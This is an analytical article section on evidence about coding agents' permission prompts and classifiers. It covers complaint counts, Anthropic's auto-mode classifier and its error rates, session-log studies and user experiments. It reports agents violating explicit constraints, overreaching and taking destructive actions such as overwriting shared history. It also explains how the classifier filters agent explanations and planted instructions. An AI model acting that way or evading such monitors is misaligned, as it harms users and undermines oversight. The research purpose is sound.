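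The way labels are assigned can also change over time. azkore found that in March 2026 a Claude model labeled every new issue in the Claude Code tracker. If Anthropic changes the model or its instructions, the share of "bug" labels could jump without any change in what users write. A researcher who sees such a jump should take perhaps 100 reports from each side of it, hide the dates and labels, and classify them all with one codebook. If the difference disappears, the change in labeling caused it. Herzig and colleagues needed about four minutes per report, so two people could each read all 200 reports in about 13 hours.

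### Reports written by AI, and campaigns

AI assistance raises the chance that a blocked user reports the problem. If that chance rises from 1% to 2%, complaints double even if no more users are blocked. Hernanz writes that coding agents have made detailed reports easier to file and greatly increased their number. Next.js receives an average of 36 reports a week, but it received 218 between August 10 and September 4, 2026, or about 61 a week. These figures don't separate the effect of AI from growth in the number of users.

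The extra reports can reduce another bias, since AI can help beginners and people who don't write English well to file them. But a polished report is no longer a sign that someone investigated carefully. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* that "AI coding slop", long, poor-quality material that takes little effort to produce, may fill the places researchers study. They also expect an arms race between AI models and the tools that detect their writing.

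A researcher therefore can't rely on software to remove the AI-written reports, and removing them all would be a mistake anyway. Claude wrote azkore's analysis, for example, but the analysis includes a note on how the estimates were made. A report's value as evidence depends on whether it contains something others can check, such as a log, a version number or steps that reproduce the failure.

An organized campaign is hard to tell from a widely shared annoyance, because both produce many similar posts in a short time. In the Mozilla tracker, about 5% of reports had comments from people who never filed a report themselves. Ko and Chilana read 40 of these reports and found that they concerned contentious design choices, such as tabs and bookmarks. Most of the comments expressed agreement, frustration or confusion about the process. Agent restrictions are at least as contentious, and some users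 have money at stake. One developer had a business adapting board wargames, which Claude Code then refused to work on.

A complaint can be accurate even if the person making it has a stake in the outcome, so the researcher should mark such posts instead of deleting them. If 120 people post about a restriction in two days and only 30 describe an incident of their own, the researcher can report both numbers. The posts from the other 90 show that the subject attracted attention, but not that the restriction blocked the people who wrote them.

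### What the study of coding agents adds

Data from GitHub can mislead. In *The promises and perils of mining GitHub*, Kalliamvakou, Singer and colleagues (2014) found that most projects there were personal and inactive. They also found that almost 40% of pull requests, which are proposed code changes, did not appear as merged even though developers had merged them.

In January 2026 Robbes and colleagues updated these warnings for coding agents, based on their own experience studying them. They write about the traces that agents leave in code, but several of their warnings also apply to complaints. One is that much agent use leaves no public trace. More than 40% of projects with signs of a coding agent had none in their commits, the recorded changes to the code. Dividing the number of complaints by the number of visible agent commits would therefore be risky, especially since some agents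 sign their commits by default and others don't.

Most projects on GitHub are open source, so their agent use may differ greatly from use in companies. Many open-source developers pay for their own subscriptions and choose cheaper ones, while companies may spend over $1,000 a month on one developer. Public trackers therefore probably contain too few complaints from employees whose company sets the restrictions, and who may take their complaints to an administrator instead. Robbes and colleagues suggest looking for open-source projects to which companies contribute heavily.

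When a product offers several models, the traces often don't show which one did the work. A report of a refusal that mentions only Cursor or GitHub Copilot can't be attributed to a specific model.

Agents also change so quickly that old search methods stop working. A file called AGENTS.md used to indicate that a project used Codex, but other agents adopted it, so it now shows only that a project uses some agent. Robbes and colleagues recommend repeating studies regularly and keeping a shared list of search methods with the dates when each was valid. Both practices would also help in searching for complaints, since the name of a setting or the wording of an error message may change between versions.

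Their paper also points to evidence about silent users in the agent configuration files that some projects publish. These files can list the actions that the agent may take alone, those that need approval and those that the project forbids. They can show that a team has allowed every command, even if it never complained about prompts. This evidence also has gaps, because an estimated 20% of projects with agent configuration or instruction files keep all of them out of the public record, and other developers store their settings elsewhere.

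### Claims that need a denominator

Some claims, such as the claim that a problem exists, do not depend on how many people were exposed to it. If one user reports that `git push` fails in Claude Code's sandbox and another person reproduces the failure with the same version, that is enough to show that the problem exists.

Reports can also establish how a problem works if someone changes one thing at a time or finds the cause in the code. Further reports of the same fault add little support for the explanation, but a single report that doesn't fit it may overturn it.

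Reports only partly support claims about which versions have a problem. A reproduced report shows that the problem affects the version the user was running. A lack of reports about another version is little evidence that the problem is absent there, because few people may have used that version, so someone has to test it.

If complaints about one error message in a product triple the day after a release, the cause is probably a change in the product or in the attention it receives, since the number of users is unlikely to have tripled overnight. The size of the increase still doesn't show how many people the release affected.

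Estimating how common a restriction is from complaint counts requires both the number of users and how likely blocked users are to complain. Suppose one product has 300 complaints and 3 million users, and another has 100 complaints and 500,000 users. The second has twice as many complaints per user. But if its users are twice as likely to report a problem, the two products block equal shares of their users.

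Differences in how products record work can change rankings even when researchers have a denominator. Robbes and colleagues give an example from a website that tracks how often developers accept each agent's pull requests. In October 2025 the acceptance rate was 86.6% for Codex and 63.2% for Copilot. Codex users tend to revise the work privately before publishing it, while Copilot opens a draft and improves it in public. Without drafts, Copilot's rate was 93.1%. Claude Code was missing from the ranking because it had only recently begun producing pull requests.

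Net demand, the number of users who want a restriction looser minus the number who want it tighter, is even harder to estimate because it depends on the size of both groups, including people who would object only if the developer changed the restriction. A tracker with 90 requests to loosen a restriction and 10 to tighten it could reflect two groups of equal size, if users who want it looser are nine times as likely to post.

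## Checking reports against usage data, surveys and experiments

Issue trackers don't record sessions in which nobody complained. Providers keep records of those sessions, some developers publish their own session logs, and researchers can survey users or watch them respond to approval prompts in an experiment. These sources also have gaps, but they help answer questions that public reports leave open, such as how closely people read the prompts and how often agents overstep.

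### What a 93% approval rate shows

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. Complaints can't reveal this rate, because people don't file a report about a prompt they approved without trouble. The high rate is consistent with the many complaints about excessive prompts, since users let the agent continue after most of these interruptions.

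Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading. That may be right, but the rate alone can't show it, because it also depends on how many of the proposed actions were acceptable. Suppose three users each see 1,000 prompts, 70 of which are for actions they wouldn't want.

| User | Acceptable actions approved (of 930) | Unwanted actions approved (of 70) | Approval rate |
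|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every prompt | 930 | 0 | 93% |
| Pays attention some of the time | 895 | 35 | 93% |
| Rejects 7% at random | 865 | 65 | 93% |

The first user stops 70 unwanted actions and the last stops five, but they have the same approval rate. A 93% rate can therefore mean that most of the actions were safe, that users approved them out of fatigue, or some of each. Even when users approve nearly all prompts, the prompts may be worthwhile if one of the rejected actions would have wiped a production database.

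The rate also leaves out prompts that users have already switched off. Anthropic's August figures show that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permissions, and that 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Between March and August, the share of prompts that users rejected fell from 7% to 3%. Growing fatigue, more reliable models or a change in who still saw prompts could each explain the fall. Later rates will be even harder to compare because, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), sessions on every plan start in auto mode from version 2.1.283, so many of the people who still see a prompt for each action will have chosen to.

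In Zhong and colleagues' collection, users had switched approvals off in 80 of 290 reports (28%). If the 25% figure also held across all the sessions that could have produced these reports, sessions without approvals produced reports only about 14% more often than the rest. This comparison is rough, because the 25% covers one product at a later date, and people who bypass permissions may work in disposable environments or run longer sessions. Even so, the 28% is weak evidence that working without approvals is unusually dangerous.

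To tell whether users approve actions out of inattention or because the actions are safe, researchers have to know in advance which actions are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, and the published totals allow a full comparison between auto mode and the testers.

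| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%. The testers rejected about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That decline is much better evidence of fatigue than the approval rate, although sessions with many prompts may have differed in other ways.

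The testers were not protecting their own projects, so developers with something to lose may have a higher rejection rate than 13.6%. Anthropic also published the study to justify its new default. In the company's usage data, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. But a plan gives users more to disagree with than a single command does, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of attention.

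### How auto mode decides, and how often it is wrong

In auto mode, most actions other than reading files and editing the project go to the classifier, which checks them in two stages. The first is a fast yes-or-no filter that errs toward blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons through the same information before deciding.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the classifier's decision, and removes the results of tool calls because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user how to proceed.

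Anthropic's March post gives error rates for three sets of actions.

| Test set | Error | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what an employee wanted | Actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the 52 from sessions in which an employee denied the action or somebody flagged it afterward, so overreach that nobody noticed is missing. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it took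 a request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a project's shared history. The 0.4% comes from the company's own staff, whose tasks and setups may differ from its customers'.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81% of risky actions in that test and blocked 19.8% of harmless ones.

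Even if the classifier wrongly blocks only 0.4% of harmless actions, users may file many complaints. At that rate, a long session with 500 harmless actions has two wrongful blocks on average, and 100,000 such sessions have 200,000. If users report one in every 1,000 of these blocks, the tracker receives 200 complaints. A long list of wrongful blocks is therefore compatible with Anthropic's figure and doesn't show that the classifier has become worse.

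Most of the blocks a user sees may also be mistaken. Suppose the same session contains one dangerous action, which the classifier catches 83% of the time. On average, the session then has 2 mistaken blocks and 0.83 correct ones, so about seven in ten blocks are mistaken. A user who writes that auto mode "mostly blocks harmless things" could be describing a classifier that works as well as Anthropic reports.

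Anthropic calls false positives "survivable" because Claude usually finds another way to do the task. A provider can use its logs to count blocks that users never notice, but someone still has to judge whether each was correct. Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, found a denial in about 10% of its sessions, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. But if the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one wrongful block, so false alarms alone could have produced Gusto's figure.

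Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. This measure is closer to what users care about than an error rate on test commands. But the sessions came only from accounts that share data for training, a model graded the harm, and people who had chosen auto mode at that time may have worked on different tasks. The comparison also doesn't show what share of each mode's sessions the pipeline flagged, which readers would need to compare overall risk.

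### What session logs add

Session logs record what users and agents wrote and did, including in sessions that went well. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 logs from 1,639 software projects for places where a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. GPT-5.4 found 29,896 candidate episodes and kept 16,118 after a second pass. Two people checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

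In 38% of the episodes, the agent violated an explicit limit or instruction from the developer, and in 10% it went beyond the request on its own initiative. Because the number of sessions is known, these shares convert to about 30 violations and eight cases of overreach per 100 sessions. Some sessions contained several episodes, so the share of sessions affected is lower.

Violations of constraints or instructions are the most common failure in both the logs and the trackers. Al Hasan and Biswas gave this label to 40.4% of their 547 safety failures, close to the 38% in the logs, although the two teams defined their categories differently. The severity results differ widely. Al Hasan and Biswas rated about 60% of their incidents as high severity or critical. In the logs, 90.5% of episodes cost the developer only effort or trust, 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes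 (0.07%), or about one per 1,900 sessions, caused damage that was hard to reverse.

We would expect this difference if people mostly post about disasters. But the number 11 is unreliable, because GPT-5.4's severity ratings matched the experts' in only 64% of the cases checked. Developers may also be less willing to publish a log in which they lost something important.

Logs and posts also seem to disagree about the trend. Mittal and colleagues found that ignored instructions and similar lapses made up a shrinking share of failures reported on Reddit, while Tang and colleagues found that violated constraints made up a growing share of problems in logs between February 2025 and April 2026. But the totals were changing too. In the logs, problems of all kinds became less frequent per user message, so violations may have become rarer even as their share grew. Neither trend alone shows whether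 agents follow instructions better than they used to.

The logs contain much less about restrictions that were too strict. None of Tang and colleagues' categories covers a sandbox or classifier that stops legitimate work. The study also leaves out developers who rejected a change or fixed the code by hand without mentioning it in the chat. Some complaints about excessive caution are counted as violated instructions, because the developer had told the agent to stop asking for confirmation. A researcher who read the 38% as demand for tighter limits would wrongly include developers who wanted fewer interruptions.

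People who publish their sessions are not typical users, and the mix of sessions affects the results. Violations made up 49% of episodes in command-line sessions but 32% in code editors. Part of the data came from *SWE-chat*, which changed between April and September 2026. It grew from 205 to 707 projects, Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 68.8%, and the dataset's measure of agents' coding efficiency rose from 44.3% to 59.4%. A study that uses such a dataset should therefore name the release, just as a study of complaints should name the product version.

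Most of these logs show what went wrong between a user and an agent, but not how often a particular restriction worked. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) counted how often a guard he had written blocked commands in 74 of his own Claude Code sessions. The guard checks every shell command before it runs. In less than a month, it blocked 13 of 19 commands to delete whole folders and all four attempts to overwrite a project's shared history. Probably none of these 17 blocks would appear in an issue tracker, since the guard was his own and did what he wanted.

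The counts alone don't show whether the guard missed the other six deletions or was meant to allow them. They also don't show how many of the 17 blocks prevented real damage. The guard made both kinds of mistakes that users report in commercial products. It blocked a harmless edit because the text quoted a forbidden command, and the same false alarm happened again weeks later. It also missed a destructive Git command when the agent put an extra option in the middle.

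Hassanzadeh Aliabadi then tested whether the guard was still needed, which complaints alone can't show. He copied the project as it was before an earlier accident, in which an agent had wiped uncommitted notes, and gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same task three times with the guard and three times without. The model never tried the destructive command. Six runs are too few to justify removing the guard, because an agent that tried the command in 39% of runs would still have a 5% chance of avoiding it in all six. But all 30 of his test runs, which covered five old failures, took only ten minutes and cost about $3.55.

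### What users say about their own habits

Through surveys and interviews, researchers can reach people who have never filed a report and ask them why they approved something. In the survey of 107 people by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully and 33.6% said they had become less careful. Their attention also varied with the request. 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests.

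These answers are hard to reconcile with the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught. If nearly half of users read carefully and recognized danger, the catch rate should have been several times higher. The testers may have cared less than people do about their own projects, or the survey respondents may have overestimated how carefully they read. People can also read a command carefully and still not understand what it will do.

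Salerno and colleagues argue that repeated approvals may reflect habit or deadlines rather than a preference. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. A system that learns from past approvals could therefore treat a tired user's clicks as lasting permission.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about seven types of action. They found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The share for any single type was much lower, from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Salerno and colleagues asked a more general question and found that 20.6% approved requests by default. A writer could therefore cite real survey answers to claim either that a fifth of developers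 don't check what they approve or that almost two-thirds don't.

Wu and colleagues point out that approving without close review can be reasonable for familiar or low-risk actions, but the habit did not follow risk very closely. It was about as common among developers who carefully reviewed most of the agent's code (61%) as among the others (67%). It was more common among people who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%), and the association remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees had become more cautious after reading "horror stories", but there is no sign in this survey that such knowledge generally makes people more cautious.

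A careless approval may matter less if the user watches the agent afterward. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% said they followed the agent's output and stepped in when necessary. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic's usage data from February 2026 showed that new Claude Code users automatically approved everything in about 20% of sessions, and that people gave the agent more autonomy as they gained experience. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, as Wu and colleagues note. So users who have switched off prompts may still be overseeing the agent. This is hard to learn from trackers, because such users appear there mainly after something has gone wrong.

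Surveys have similar problems to public reports. Salerno and colleagues recruited partly on Reddit, so some respondents may be the kind of people who post complaints. Wu and colleagues studied only current users, which leaves out anyone who gave up on agents because of their restrictions. They also cut 583 submissions to 203 by removing duplicates, suspiciously fast answers and a few from respondents that identified themselves as bots or language models.

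### When users write the rules

An experiment can show what people do when they get the control that many of them request. In Yan's experiment, 35 of the 113 participants wrote standing rules for a simulated assistant. One comparison group had to decide on all 18 of the assistant's actions, including seven that went beyond the task. In the other, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participants.

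| | Approved each action | Model reviewed first | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote rules saw fewer prompts but also blocked a smaller share of excessive actions. They mostly chose "ask", and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action. If they had approved only 40%, they would have blocked about 61% of excessive actions, nearly the same as that group. Nearly all of the gap therefore came from how people answered the prompts rather than from the rules themselves. The experiment doesn't show why the rule writers approved more often.

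Yan added participants to the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment, but the result was similar without them. The difference between the rule writers and the group with a model reviewer is less certain, because it was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The model-reviewer group's result is also weak evidence of how well automatic review works, because the model passed all seven excessive actions to the participants, who made the final decision.

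People who approved each action in Yan's experiment stopped 60% of the excessive ones, while Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Yan's participants answered only 18 prompts, which described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were excessive. Anthropic's testers had to notice a single dangerous shell command, sometimes after dozens of harmless ones. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but people may do much better with fewer and clearer prompts, so Anthropic's result doesn't show that they can't supervise an agent through prompts at all.

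### Granting users the control they ask for

Trackers and surveys both show that many users want more control over what agents may do. On Cursor's forum, people ask for approvals that expire or apply only to certain commands. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 56.1% wanted finer controls over permissions or resources. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers give agents more autonomy, 34% of the 175 usable answers mentioned limits such as permissions and security safeguards, and 19% mentioned ways to undo mistakes.

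People often use such controls less precisely than their requests suggest. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing certain shell commands without a prompt. It adds that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which can run almost anything. If the last two figures are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule gave the agent practically unlimited access to the shell. If they are shares of the rule writers, about half did. Yan's participants, by contrast, chose "allow" for only 10 of 140 rules. The command-line users may have written their rules to end prompts that were already annoying them, while Yan's participants had to decide before seeing any prompts.

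Neither group made much use of rules as precise limits, so another settings page may do little to protect users. Yan proposes showing users which actions a rule would send back to them for approval, and suggesting narrower rules based on their decisions. For example, after a user approves several messages to one person, the assistant could offer to allow messages to that person only. Salerno and colleagues' warning about tired users applies here, because the user may have approved those messages without much thought. Asking the user to confirm the new rule helps only if they read that prompt more carefully than the earlier ones.

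Giving people control can also be justified even when they block less. Yan defined an action as excessive if the task didn't require it, but a user may still want such an action. All 31 rule writers who were prompted about a call to the airport to confirm a flight agreed to it, and they may have been glad of the call. The actions participants allowed also matched their earlier preferences about as well with rules as with a model reviewer. A developer has little reason to overrule the user's choice on an action like the airport call, which mostly concerns the user.

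The argument is weaker when a mistake harms other people, for example when an agent publishes a company's code. In auto mode, the classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even at the user's request. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. An organization can add similar rules, which employees can't override by asking the agent.
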